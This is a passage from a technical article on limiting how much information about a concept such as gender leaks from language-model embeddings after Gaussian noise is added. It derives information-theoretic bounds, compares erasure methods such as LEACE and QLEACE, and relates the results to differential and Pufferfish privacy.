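At d = 1, the cap and the exact leakage differ by less than 0.2%. Guo, Shamai and Verdú discovered an identity that explains why. Rescale the label to X = (C − p)/√(p(1−p)), which has mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that an observer wants to estimate X from T with the smallest average squared error. The best estimate is the average value of X given T, and the error that remains is the *minimum mean-square error*, or MMSE. When the noise drowns the signal, the best estimate is always 0 and the MMSE is 1. As the SNR grows, the MMSE falls towards 0. The identity, now usually called I-MMSE, states that

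dI/dSNR = ½·MMSE(SNR).

Each small increase in the SNR therefore adds information in proportion to how uncertain the observer still is. The total leakage is half the area under the MMSE curve from zero to the actual SNR.

Guo and colleagues prove the identity by splitting the noise into two parts. One observer sees the signal after the first part is added, and another sees it after both. If the second part is tiny, the first observer's advantage is equivalent to one extra, extremely noisy measurement of X. Such a measurement provides information equal to half its SNR times the variance of X. Here that variance is the second observer's remaining uncertainty about X, and its average is the MMSE.

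All three limits on leakage follow from the shape of this curve. The MMSE is never above 1, so the leakage is at most SNR/2. An observer who just multiplies the coordinate by a constant can achieve an error of 1/(1 + SNR) for any label distribution. The best estimate does at least as well, so the curve never rises above 1/(1 + SNR), and the leakage is at most half the area under that bound, which is ½ ln(1 + SNR). Guo, Wu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Estimation in Gaussian Noise* that only a Gaussian input has an MMSE equal to 1/(1 + SNR) at any positive SNR. The leakage also can't exceed h(p), which is half the area under the whole curve, out to an infinite SNR, because an observer with almost no noise learns the label completely.

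For a balanced label, the best estimate of X is a tanh function of the observed coordinate. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a linear estimate is nearly as accurate as the best one when the signal is weak. Even at SNR = 1, the best estimate has an error of 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the linear estimate.

The later paper by Guo, Wu and colleagues also shows how much the label's distribution matters at low SNR. Integrating its series for the MMSE gives

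I(C;T) ≈ SNR/2 − SNR²/4 + (2 − s²)·SNR³/12,

where s is the skewness of X. The first two terms are the same for every distribution. Skewness is zero for a balanced label, while for p = 0.1 its square is 7.1, which makes the third term negative. The earlier paper had left out the skewness, and the later one corrects this. The cap itself does not depend on the series.

The agreement at low SNR also holds for α-mutual information, a family of measures that includes ordinary mutual information at α = 1. In *α-Mutual Information for the Gaussian Noise Channel*, Milanian, Dytso and Cardone (2026) prove that the first-order term again depends only on the variance of the input, multiplied by α/2. For the same weak signal, leakage measured with α = 2 would therefore be about twice as large as with α = 1.

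### How much noise a leakage limit requires

To choose the noise, set the cap to at most ε and solve for the variance. With isotropic noise, this gives

σ² ≥ p(1−p)‖δ‖²/(e^(2ε) − 1).

Suppose the company accepts a leakage of 0.01 nats about gender in its balanced collection. Then e^0.02 − 1 ≈ 0.0202, and σ² must be at least 0.25/0.0202 ≈ 12.4 times ‖δ‖². The noise in each direction therefore needs a standard deviation of at least about 3.5 times the separation between women and men. At that minimum, the two groups are 0.28 noise standard deviations apart, and the best probe may still guess gender correctly about 55.7% of the time. This reveals little about one person, but over a thousand biographies it amounts to about 57 more correct guesses than chance would give.

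The general formula for converting leakage to accuracy, which holds for any kind of release, allows a probe up to 57.1% accuracy at this leakage. With Gaussian noise and a weak, balanced signal, the best probe's advantage over chance is about four-fifths of what that formula permits. A more exact formula for the leakage would barely reduce the noise needed, because at this noise level the cap exceeds the exact value by less than a ten-millionth of a nat.

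For small ε, the required σ is approximately ‖δ‖·√(p(1−p)/(2ε)), so cutting the leakage by a factor of four requires doubling the noise. The noise must be 1.06 times the separation at ε = 0.1 and 11.2 times the separation at ε = 0.001, where the best accuracies are 68.1% and 51.8%, respectively.

If the company doesn't know p, it can replace p(1−p) with its largest possible value, ¼, and the cap will hold for every p. For a collection with 10% women, p(1−p) is 0.09, and noise of 2.1 times the separation would be enough for ε = 0.01. But that label also has less entropy, so the same leakage is a larger share of it.

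With anisotropic noise, the condition becomes p(1−p)·δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ e^(2ε) − 1, and many different covariances satisfy it. The designer could put most of the noise along δ and much less elsewhere, but a small component of δ in a low-noise direction can then dominate the leakage. Suppose δ = (1, 0.01), and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.52 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The first coordinate alone meets the limit of 0.01 nats. The shift in the second coordinate is only 0.01, but it is as large as the noise there and raises the cap to 0.12 nats. This design therefore needs an accurate estimate of δ's direction, which is difficult to get from a sample.

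### More than two classes

The company might instead want to hide a concept with several values, such as a profession. Let class k have probability p_k and mean μ_k, and let μ be the overall mean. The *between-class covariance*

B = Σₖ p_k (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

measures how far the class means spread out and in which directions. (Here Σₖ means a sum over the classes.) The derivation is the same as before, except that the entropy of a Gaussian vector depends on the determinant of its covariance. With Id for the identity matrix, the result is

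I(C;T) ≤ ½ ln det(Id + Σ⁻¹B).

For two classes, B equals p(1−p)δδᵀ and the determinant is 1 + SNR, so the bound reduces to the earlier cap. *Privacy protection under the exposure of systems' prior information* (2025) derives a formula of the same form for a general noise covariance by subtracting two Gaussian entropies. The signal in that paper is a Gaussian data vector, so the formula gives the exact information about the whole vector. For class labels, it gives only an upper bound because a finite set of means cannot have a Gaussian distribution.

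With isotropic noise, the cap is the sum of ½ ln(1 + λ/σ²) over the eigenvalues λ of B, which are the variances of the class means along perpendicular directions. With K classes, B has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. Suppose three professions are equally common and their means form an equilateral triangle with sides of length σ. Both eigenvalues are then σ²/6, so the cap is ln(7/6) ≈ 0.154 nats, compared with 0.112 for two classes at the same distance. To lower the cap to 0.01 nats, σ would have to be about 4.1 times the side of the triangle, compared with 3.5 times the distance between the means for two classes.

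The cap grows slowly as more classes are added at the same distance. For ten equally likely professions, each σ away from every other, it is 0.220 nats, and it stays below 0.25 nats for any number of professions. The entropy of the label keeps growing as ln K, where K is the number of classes. With many classes, an observer may therefore learn a small fraction of the information in the label and still tell two particular professions apart as well as if they were the only two.

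### Natural variation is not guaranteed noise

The cap leaves out W, the natural variation among people of the same gender. Differences in profession or style along δ can also obscure gender. W can be counted as noise *if* it is Gaussian with the same covariance Σ_W for women and men. The total noise then has covariance Σ_W + Σ, and the SNR falls to p(1−p)·δᵀ(Σ_W + Σ)⁻¹δ. *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning* (2025) uses a model of this type for gene-expression data, in which an auxiliary signal passes through natural variation and then measurement noise. Both add to the noise in its formula. The paper describes this as a toy model in which every part is assumed to be Gaussian.

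The saving can be large, but the Gaussian formula can understate the leakage when W is not Gaussian. If the biographies already varied along δ with a standard deviation of 3.52‖δ‖, the formula would call for no added noise at ε = 0.01. W would have the same standard deviation if it took only two values along δ, +3.52‖δ‖ and −3.52‖δ‖, each for half of the women and half of the men. Without added noise, the coordinate along δ would then take four distinct values, two for women and two for men, so each value would reveal the person's gender. The leakage would be 0.693 nats instead of 0.01.

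More generally, Eftekhari and Papyan's theorem shows that when the signal is Gaussian, Gaussian noise lets through less information than any other noise with the same variance. The two-valued example shows that non-Gaussian noise can also leak more about a binary label. A histogram of W that looks like a bell curve doesn't rule out this extra leakage, because W can have fine structure that a sample of biographies is too small to show.

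The added noise N needs no such assumption, because the company draws it from a random number generator, independently of the biography and with a covariance the company chose. *PAC Privacy* (2022) relies on the same fact to protect the inputs of programs whose inner workings nobody has analysed.

*PAC Privacy* and its follow-up, *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025), limit the information about the program's whole input, I(X;T). They use the log-determinant formula, but with the covariance of the entire output in place of B. Natural variation then counts as signal, because it also reveals something about the input. This bound holds for any deterministic program, so it needs no assumption about W, and by the data processing inequality it limits I(C;T) too. However, it is much higher than the bound for a single concept. If the embeddings vary with a standard deviation of ‖δ‖ in each of 768 directions,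 noise of 3.52‖δ‖ caps the information about the whole biography at 29.8 nats, compared with 0.01 nats for gender, provided that gender only shifts the embedding. *Residual-PAC Privacy* adds that the whole-input bound is conservative when the outputs are not Gaussian.

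## What if the concept is also encoded elsewhere in the activation?

The cap ½ ln(1 + SNR) uses a single vector, δ, to represent the difference between women's and men's embeddings. If gender only shifted the embedding by δ, the company would need noise only along δ, because the other 767 directions would have the same distribution for both groups. But real embeddings can encode gender in other ways, and then noise along δ alone gives no guarantee.

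### What the untouched directions reveal

Suppose the company picks a direction, the unit vector v, and adds noise only there. Outsiders then receive two things: the noisy coordinate S = vᵀH + N, and U, the rest of the embedding, which is unchanged. The *chain rule* for mutual information splits the leakage accordingly:

I(C;T) = I(C;U) + I(C;S | U).

The first term is what the untouched directions reveal. The second is what the noisy coordinate adds for an observer who already knows U, and it is the only one that the noise limits:

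I(C;S | U) ≤ ½ ln(1 + Var(vᵀH)/σ²).

For an observer who knows U, S depends on gender only through vᵀH, so it cannot carry more information about gender than about vᵀH. Its information about vᵀH is the entropy of S given U minus the entropy of the noise. Knowing U cannot raise the entropy of S, and S has variance Var(vᵀH) + σ², so the Gaussian maximum from the previous section bounds its entropy and gives the formula.

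The formula includes the whole variance of the embedding along v, not only the part due to gender, because variation unrelated to gender can reveal it when combined with U. Let B be a coin flip, +1 or −1, that is independent of gender. Suppose vᵀH = B, while one untouched coordinate equals B for women and −B for men. Each coordinate alone has the same distribution for both groups, but comparing their signs reveals gender with certainty, so the noise along v has to hide B.

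The first term does not contain σ, and it can be as large as the label's entropy, h(p).

Suppose the embedding contains the gender label C in two perpendicular coordinates, so that H = (C, C). The company trains a linear probe that happens to rely on the first coordinate, and adds noise there with a standard deviation of 3.52. The first coordinate now leaks at most 0.01 nats, but the second still reveals gender completely, so the total leakage is 0.693 nats. It would be the same if the second copy were a thousand times smaller. Attacks on low-rank noise project out the noisy directions and use the others. Redundant copies are a realistic worry, since Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of projection on the GloVe vectors.

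A concept can leak through a difference in spread even when the means are equal. Suppose that along some direction perpendicular to v, men's values follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and women's follow N(0, 9). The means are equal, so this direction contributes nothing to δ. Yet guessing "woman" when the value is more than 1.57 from zero, and "man" otherwise, is right 74.2% of the time. With 100 independent directions of this kind, an observer who adds up the squared values is almost never wrong.

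If the company knew δ exactly, choosing v = δ/‖δ‖ would prevent the first failure, because δ includes every difference in means. It would not prevent the second. Isotropic noise would not prevent it either if the company set the noise level from δ, because when the means are equal, the SNR is zero and the formula gives a noise level of zero. A general guarantee needs noise in every direction in which the groups may differ, and a distance measure that covers all their differences.

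### A bound from the distance between the groups

The *Wasserstein-2 distance*, W₂, is such a measure. A *coupling* pairs up two whole distributions, for example by matching every man's embedding with a woman's. W₂² is the smallest average squared distance within pairs that any coupling can achieve. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The cap for a simple shift extends to any two distributions through a short derivation:

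1. Draw a pair (A₀, A₁) from the best coupling, with A₀ distributed like men's embeddings and A₁ like women's. Do this without looking at C.
2. Draw C, and let H be A₁ if C = 1 and A₀ if C = 0. H and C then have the same joint distribution as in the real data, so the leakage is the same too.
3. Show the observer the pair as well as T. Extra information cannot reduce what the observer learns, and the pair is independent of C. Hence I(C;T) ≤ I(C;T | A₀, A₁).
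4. For any given pair (a₀, a₁), the observer only has to work out which of two known points the noise was added to. This is the binary channel from the previous section, with a₁ − a₀ in place of δ, so the leakage is at most ½ ln(1 + p(1−p)‖a₁ − a₀‖²/σ²).
5. Average over all pairs. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average.

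The average squared distance within pairs is W₂², which gives

I(C;T) ≤ ½ ln(1 + p(1−p)W₂²/σ²).

For a pure shift, W₂ equals ‖δ‖ and the bound reduces to the earlier cap. Otherwise it is higher, because

W₂² = ‖δ‖² + R²,

where R is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the groups after subtracting each group's own mean. The derivation makes no assumption about the shape of either distribution. It needs only a finite W₂ and Gaussian noise that is independent of the embedding and the label.

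For anisotropic noise with covariance Σ, the company should multiply each embedding by Σ^(−1/2) before measuring the distance, and then set σ = 1. The rescaled distance is very large if the groups differ in a direction with almost no noise, and infinite if that direction has no noise, which is why adding noise along a single direction fails.

Lugosi and Neu (2022) prove a closely related lemma in *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis*. If isotropic Gaussian noise is added to two distributions, the KL divergence between the resulting distributions is at most W₂²/(2σ²). Lugosi and Neu study how much a learning algorithm's output depends on its training data, and they add the noise so that the divergence stays finite even when the original distributions do not overlap. Their proof also uses a coupling and applies Jensen's inequality to the KL divergence, which is jointly convex in its two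 arguments.

The lemma also limits leakage, with one extra step. The leakage is never more than the average divergence of the two noisy groups from any common reference distribution. As the reference, take the distribution of the weighted average pA₁ + (1−p)A₀, plus noise. Its squared distance from the women's distribution is (1−p)²W₂², and from the men's it is p²W₂². Weighting these by p and 1−p gives p(1−p)W₂², so by the lemma

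I(C;T) ≤ p(1−p)W₂²/(2σ²).

Since ln(1 + x) never exceeds x, the logarithmic bound is at least as tight as the linear one. The two bounds nearly agree when the noise is strong, which is the case that matters most for privacy.

### One direction and a hundred

The groups with equal means make a good test. In one direction, men's values follow N(0, 1) and women's follow N(0, 9). The best coupling pairs a man at z with a woman at 3z. The distance between them is 2|z|, so W₂² = 4. With noise of σ = 5 and a balanced label, the bound is

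½ ln(1 + ¼ × 4/25) = ½ ln 1.04 ≈ 0.020 nats.

If the embedding has 100 independent directions like this one, the squared distances add up to W₂² = 400. The bound becomes ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.805 nats, which is more than the label's entropy of 0.693 nats, so it doesn't rule out any amount of leakage. The version based on Lugosi and Neu's lemma gives 2 nats.

These groups are simple enough that we can check whether the leakage is high, which a useless bound does not prove. After the noise, each coordinate has variance 26 for men and 34 for women. An observer who adds up the 100 squared values gets about 2,600 for a man and 3,400 for a woman, with standard deviations of about 370 and 480. The best rule is to guess "woman" when the total is above 2,964.

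| | Bound on leakage | Actual leakage | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 0.020 nats | 0.0044 nats | 53.2% |
| 100 directions | 0.805 nats | 0.31 nats | 82.8% |

The groups have therefore become distinguishable when the whole vector is used, even though the noise is five times as large as the men's spread, larger than the women's, and hides gender well in any single direction.

The bound was loose in both cases, for two reasons. The first is easy to fix by replacing the logarithm in step 4 with the exact formula for the binary channel. By the I-MMSE identity, the exact leakage is also a concave function of SNR, so step 5 still works. For 100 directions, this lowers the bound from 0.805 nats to 0.633, which is still valid but only slightly below the label's entropy.

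The second reason is that the derivation assumes the observer knows the only candidates are a man at z and a woman at 3z, but a real observer doesn't know this. Knowing the pair helps little when the groups differ by a shift, because the difference then has the same direction in every pair. It helps a lot when the groups have equal means, because the woman's value is then above the man's in some pairs and below it in others, and a real observer can't tell which.

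The cost shows up in the noise. To meet a leakage limit of 0.01 nats for the 100 directions, the bound requires σ ≈ 70, while σ ≈ 14 would actually be enough. For a balanced label, groups with equal means and strong noise, the leakage is approximately

‖Σ₁ − Σ₀‖²/(16σ⁴),

where Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariances of the women's and men's embeddings, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Doubling the noise therefore cuts the actual leakage by a factor of about 16, while the bound falls only by a factor of about 4. A company that knew both distributions were Gaussian could rely on such a calculation. If it does not know their shape, the approximation is not a guarantee.

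Rare outliers can also inflate W₂. If all embeddings coincide except for 1% of the women's, which lie 100 units away, then W₂² = 0.01 × 100² = 100, and the bound requires σ ≈ 35 for a limit of 0.01 nats. But even without noise, the best probe is right only 50.5% of the time. Stopping the derivation before Jensen's inequality avoids this. The embeddings are identical in 99% of the pairs, which therefore leak nothing, and each of the other pairs leaks at most 0.693 nats. The average is at most 0.007 nats, so this collection meets the limit without noise, although the women in that 1% have no protection.

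### Measuring the distance

An estimate of W₂ must not be too low, because W₂ is part of an upper bound on leakage. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, cite a theorem that W₂ between two distributions is at least as large as W₂ between two Gaussians with the same means and covariances. If a company used the Gaussian distance to set the noise, it could therefore underestimate W₂ for embeddings that are not Gaussian, which would invalidate the guarantee, even though this distance is easy to calculate from the two groups' means and covariances.

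The distance between two finite samples errs in the other direction. W₂² is a convex function of the two distributions, so on average the samples' value is at least as high as the true one. In high dimensions, it can be far too high. Goldfeld and colleagues note that the distance between a sample of n points and the distribution they came from may shrink only as fast as n^(−1/d), where d is the dimension. (They state this for the Wasserstein-1 distance, which uses the plain distance instead of its square and is never larger than W₂.)

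For example, if 10,000 women's and 10,000 men's embeddings come from the *same* 768-dimensional Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the true W₂ is zero. But the nearest man's embedding to a typical woman's is still about 35 units away, so the W₂ between the samples is at least roughly that large. A limit of 0.01 nats would then require noise of about 125 in every direction, even though none is needed. Some privacy mechanisms also set their noise by a Wasserstein distance, so they face the same difficulty.

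### Erasing first, adding noise second

The required noise is proportional to W₂, so bringing the two groups closer together before release reduces it. Concept erasure is one way to do this. The company transforms H into an erased embedding, measures W₂ between the *erased* groups, and adds noise in proportion.

LEACE, the linear method from the first section, makes the groups' means equal, which sets ‖δ‖² to zero and leaves only R². For example, we can extend the earlier case of 100 directions with one more direction in which both groups have the same spread but their means are 40 apart. Now W₂² = 40² + 400 = 2,000, and a limit of 0.01 nats requires σ ≈ 157. After LEACE, W₂² is 400 and the limit requires σ ≈ 70, less than half as much noise.

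Applying LEACE first does not always reduce the noise needed. LEACE removes the mean difference between the groups with a projection that is generally oblique, meaning that it does not move points perpendicularly onto the remaining directions. This can stretch other differences between the groups, so W₂ can grow in the original coordinates, although it cannot grow in the rescaled coordinates that LEACE uses. The company therefore has to measure W₂ after the erasure.

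*Quadratic erasure* makes the groups' covariances equal as well as their means. Quirke and Belrose derive QLEACE, which does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the data. It applies a separate affine map to each class so that all classes have the same mean and covariance. For the men's and women's values, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the shared standard deviation is 2, so QLEACE doubles each man's value and multiplies each woman's by two-thirds. Both groups then follow N(0, 4), so W₂ is zero and the embedding needs no noise.

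This works perfectly only because both groups were Gaussian. Distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still differ. Suppose men's values follow N(0, 1), and women's are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both means are 0 and both variances are 1, so quadratic erasure changes nothing. But a value of exactly +1 or −1 identifies a woman, and the leakage is 0.693 nats. The best coupling pairs each man with a woman whose value has the same sign, which gives W₂ ≈ 0.64. Noise with σ ≈ 2.2 then guarantees a leakage of at most 0.01 nats. Neither step would be enough here without the noise.

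QLEACE has two drawbacks that LEACE does not. First, the map depends on the class, so the company must know each person's gender to erase it. Second, the erased embedding depends on gender as well as on the original embedding, so the data processing inequality does not apply and the erasure can *add* information about gender. Suppose all the original values are whole numbers. After the two maps, men's values are multiples of 2 and women's are multiples of ⅔, so any value that is not a multiple of 2 belongs to a woman. Quirke and Belrose describe the same effect in images, where pixel values start out in a box and each class's map turns it into a differently shaped box.

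Quirke and Belrose trained networks on erased image datasets to find out whether networks can still learn once the simplest differences between classes are gone. LEACE consistently slowed learning. QLEACE also slowed it in plain feedforward networks, but on the CIFAR-10 images, modern convolutional networks eventually did better on the erased data than on the original because they had learned to exploit the label information that QLEACE had injected. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. They also built an approximate version of QLEACE that applies the same map to every data point. This version cannot inject label information, but it leaves some of the difference in covariance between classes. They conclude that the known methods of quadratic erasure are unreliable.

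Added noise also protects against backfiring, as long as the company measures W₂ on the embeddings it is about to release. The derivation depends only on the distributions of the two erased groups, not on how they arose. Very fine injected patterns, like the multiples of ⅔, add little to W₂, so a small amount of noise is enough to hide them.

Erasure can also make leakage fall faster as the noise grows, a benefit that W₂ does not capture. When the noise is strong, the leakage depends mainly on the lowest-order moment in which the groups differ. If their means differ, the leakage falls as 1/σ². If the means match but the covariances do not, it falls as 1/σ⁴, as in the example with 100 directions. If both match, it falls at least as fast as 1/σ⁶. These rates assume groups without heavy tails and describe the limit of strong noise, so they do not replace the bound at a particular σ. But they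 suggest that noise added after erasure will often hide more than the bound guarantees.

### What nonlinear probes recover after erasure

The case for adding noise to an erased embedding depends on how much of the concept the erasure leaves behind. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured this in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They took activations from each model's middle layer and erased one of three concepts: gender in biographies, sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear), or whether a response is safe. For each concept, they trained a new probe, a small neural network, on 7,200 erased activations and tested it on 2,400 others.

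The experiments used three levels of erasure. The first is LEACE alone. The second adds CovMatch, which projects out the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. The third, MANCE++, continues from there with 60 rounds of small changes. Each round moves every activation in the direction that most weakens a nonlinear probe's prediction, but only within the directions in which similar natural activations vary. This restriction is meant to preserve other information. MANCE++ retrains the probe every eight rounds, since a new one may find traces that the last one missed.

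| Concept | Always guessing the majority | After LEACE | After LEACE and CovMatch | After MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

The figures are probe accuracies averaged over the 13 models. In the last column, Avitan and colleagues allowed MANCE++ to lower accuracy by at most five percentage points on a second label they wanted to preserve (profession, when the concept was gender).

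Matching the means left a lot of information about the concept behind. The worst case for gender was Llama-3.2-3B, where the probe's accuracy was still 88.9% after LEACE. Ignoring sampling error, Fano's inequality then implies a leakage of at least 0.34 nats, about half of the label's entropy. CovMatch lowered the accuracy to 79.4%, which still implies at least 0.18 nats. For sycophancy in Mistral-7B, the probe's accuracy fell from 92.0% after LEACE to 55.1% after CovMatch, the same as always guessing the majority class. The signal that LEACE left there seems to have been mostly a difference in spread along one or two directions.

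CovMatch is much weaker than full quadratic erasure because it removes only two directions. In the example with 100 directions of unequal spread, it would leave 98 of them, and W₂² would fall only from 400 to 392. CovMatch works worst on concepts spread thinly over many directions, as gender may be in these models. In one model, Gemma-3-12B, gender accuracy even rose, from 53.9% after LEACE to 60.6% after CovMatch. CovMatch applies the same projection to every activation, so it cannot have added information about gender, and the probe after LEACE must have missed information that was already there.

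The near-perfect results for MANCE++ therefore need caution. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements under a fixed probe protocol, not guarantees. They also chose which round to report by how close the probe's test accuracy came to chance, which makes the reported figures look better than a new test would. With 2,400 test examples, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a true accuracy one or two points above chance could easily go unnoticed. In their image experiments, which have 300 test images per attribute, the standard error is nearly three points. An accuracy of 52% on a balanced label is compatible with a leakage anywhere between about 0.0008 and 0.028 nats, which could be below or above the limit of 0.01.

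Simai and colleagues found less complete erasure when they ran a stronger test on a different method, their autoencoder. They used probes with five hidden layers, trained each probe three times, and kept the highest accuracy. Always guessing that the person is a man would be 53.7% accurate, because 53.7% of the people in their biographies are men.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy | Leakage implied by the probe |
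|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | at least 0.004 nats |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76% | at least 0.007 nats |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | at least 0.010 nats |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% | at least 0.03 nats |

The last column again applies Fano's inequality to the reported accuracies. For LLaMA, the probe's accuracy alone would show that the embeddings exceed a limit of 0.01 nats by a factor of three. For the other models, the lower bounds are below or about equal to the limit, so the true leakage may be on either side of it. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs, judged by the trade-off between profession and gender accuracy, so a typical run may do worse.

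These accuracies also don't determine how much noise the erased embeddings would need. If, after erasure, the women's embeddings all lay at one point and the men's at another 0.001 units away, a probe would be right every time, but noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0035 would reduce the leakage to 0.01 nats. W₂ can also be large when a probe's accuracy is near chance, because of a few outliers or a signal that the probe missed. A company that combines the two methods has to set its noise by the remaining distance between the groups, not by probe accuracy.

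## How is the noise calibrated to a chosen leakage limit?

The bounds in the last two sections give a noise level when the distance between women's and men's embeddings is known. In practice the company doesn't know that distance, so it has to use something it can enforce, assume or measure instead. This choice determines what the guarantee covers.

### Clipping every activation

A company can enforce a maximum distance by *clipping*. It picks a radius r and shortens every longer embedding to length r without changing its direction. Any two clipped embeddings are then at most 2r apart, so the Wasserstein distance W₂ between the groups is at most 2r, whatever their distributions look like. The Wasserstein bound becomes

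I(C;T) ≤ ½ ln(1 + 4p(1−p)r²/σ²).

For a balanced label, the right-hand side is ½ ln(1 + r²/σ²), and a limit of 0.01 nats requires σ ≈ 7.0r in every coordinate. A Gaussian noise vector in d dimensions is about σ√d long, so in a layer with 4,096 neurons the noise is about 450 times as long as the longest clipped activation.

A different shape of Gaussian noise would not help. The women's embeddings could all lie at one end of a diameter of the ball and the men's at the other. The cap then almost equals the true leakage, so the noise along that diameter has to be about 7r. The company doesn't know which diameter this will be, so it needs this much noise along all of them. *PAC Privacy* proves a similar result for the whole input. If Gaussian noise has to keep I(X;T) below a small limit v for every input distribution and every program with outputs of length at most r, the expected length of the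 noise must be at least of order r√d/√v.

This noise limits leakage about much more than gender. With isotropic noise, the log-determinant bound on I(X;T) is at most the total variance of H divided by 2σ², and clipping keeps that variance at or below r². Noise with σ = r/√(2ε) therefore limits the information about the entire biography to ε nats. For ε = 0.01, σ is 7.07r, which in the worst case is only about half a percent more than the noise needed to limit leakage about gender alone.

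Choosing a smaller radius reduces the noise but also shortens more of the embeddings, so the noise stays large relative to the shortened embeddings. Centring the embeddings first can reduce the noise without shortening them. If they all lie within 2 units of a point that is 20 units from the origin, the company can subtract that point and clip at r = 2 instead of r = 22. The centre must be the same for every biography.

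### The Gaussian mechanism

Clipping and then adding Gaussian noise is also a standard method in *differential privacy*, where it is called the Gaussian mechanism. Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one person's record. For every set E of possible outputs, it requires

P(E | first dataset) ≤ e^κ · P(E | second dataset) + τ,

and the same with the datasets exchanged. (Privacy researchers write ε and δ for κ and τ, but both letters have other meanings here.) A small κ means that no output is much more likely under one dataset than under the other, apart from events with a total probability of about τ. The usual formula for the noise is

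σ = Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/τ))/κ,

where Δ, the *sensitivity*, is the furthest that changing one record can move the output.

Differential privacy is practical mainly for statistics about many people. One person can change the average of n clipped embeddings by at most 2r/n, so a little noise is enough when n is large. A company that releases each embedding separately has n = 1 and Δ = 2r, and the formula then gives σ ≈ 9.7r for κ = 1 and τ = 0.00001.

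By the clipping bound, noise of 9.7r limits the leakage about a balanced label to 0.0053 nats. Someone who knew only κ and τ could prove far less. The worst release that the definition permits reveals gender outright with probability τ and otherwise outputs a flag that matches gender with probability e^κ/(1 + e^κ). This gives

I(C;T) ≤ τ ln 2 + (1−τ)·[ln 2 − h(e^κ/(1 + e^κ))],

which is 0.111 nats for the same κ and τ, about 20 times as high. A company with a leakage limit should therefore calculate the leakage from σ directly.

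### Distances between plausible distributions

The worst case assumes that the two groups could lie at opposite ends of the ball. If the company is willing to assume that they don't, it can use *Pufferfish privacy*, a generalisation of differential privacy. The designer specifies the secrets, the pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and a family of plausible data distributions. For the biographies, the only pair of secrets is "this describes a woman" and "this describes a man". The family contains every joint distribution of texts and genders that the company considers realistic.

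For every pair of secrets and every distribution in the family, the probability of any output under one secret must be within a factor of e^κ of its probability under the other. These probabilities include the randomness of both the biography and the noise, so differences between women's biographies help hide gender.

This guarantee also bounds concept leakage. An observer who starts with even odds can never move beyond e^κ to 1, so for a balanced label I(C;T) is at most ln 2 − h(e^κ/(1 + e^κ)), or about κ²/8 for small κ. A leakage limit of 0.01 nats corresponds to κ ≈ 0.284. The Pufferfish guarantee is stronger than this limit because it applies to every release. At this κ, no single embedding can move even odds beyond 57:43, whereas a limit on average leakage allows a few embeddings to reveal gender with certainty.

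Song, Wang and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data*, gave the first mechanism that works for any choice of secrets and distributions, provided that the output is a single number. Their *Wasserstein mechanism* uses the distance W_∞. While W₂ averages the squared distances within pairs, W_∞ is the *largest* distance that the best pairing cannot avoid. The mechanism has three steps:

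1. For each secret pair and each plausible distribution, work out how the output is distributed under either secret.
2. Calculate W_∞ between the two output distributions, and take the largest value over all pairs and distributions.
3. Add Laplace noise with scale W_∞/κ. Its density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, so moving the output by W_∞ changes the density by a factor of at most e^κ.

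Gaussian noise cannot give this guarantee, because the ratio of two shifted Gaussian densities grows without limit in the tails. The stricter guarantee requires more noise. If gender shifts a single number by ‖δ‖, the Laplace noise at κ = 0.284 has a standard deviation of about 5.0‖δ‖, compared with 3.5‖δ‖ for Gaussian noise that meets the same leakage limit.

Song and colleagues use a flu example to show that the Wasserstein mechanism can need less noise than a worst-case method. A database publishes how many of four people who can infect each other have flu, and it must hide each person's status. The number infected is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.15, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.1. Higher totals are more likely if a given person is ill than if that person is healthy, but the best pairing of these two distributions never moves a total by more than 2. Group differential privacy, which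 hides all four correlated records at once, has to allow for a change of 4. The Wasserstein mechanism therefore needs half as much noise in this example, and Song and colleagues prove that it never needs more than group differential privacy.

For embeddings, W_∞ is harder to work with than W₂. In the earlier example, where men's values follow N(0, 1) and women's follow N(0, 9), W₂ is 2. But W_∞ is infinite because, even under the best pairing, the distance between paired values has no upper limit. The company would have to clip the values before the mechanism could give a finite noise level.

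*Rényi Pufferfish privacy* is a compromise that permits Gaussian noise. It limits the Rényi divergence between the output distributions under the two secrets,

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α−1))·ln ∫ P(t)^α Q(t)^(1−α) dt,

to at most ρ in both directions. A larger order α puts more weight on outputs that strongly favour one secret. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the ordinary KL divergence, and it never decreases as α grows. A limit at any order above 1 therefore also limits the KL divergence, which gives I(C;T) ≤ 2p(1−p)ρ, or ρ/2 for a balanced label. With Gaussian noise, D_α is at most αW_∞²/(2σ²). At order 2, a leakage limit of 0.01 nats requires σ ≈ 7.1W_∞ by this conversion. For a pure shift, that is twice the noise that the direct calculation gives.

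### When natural variation reduces the noise

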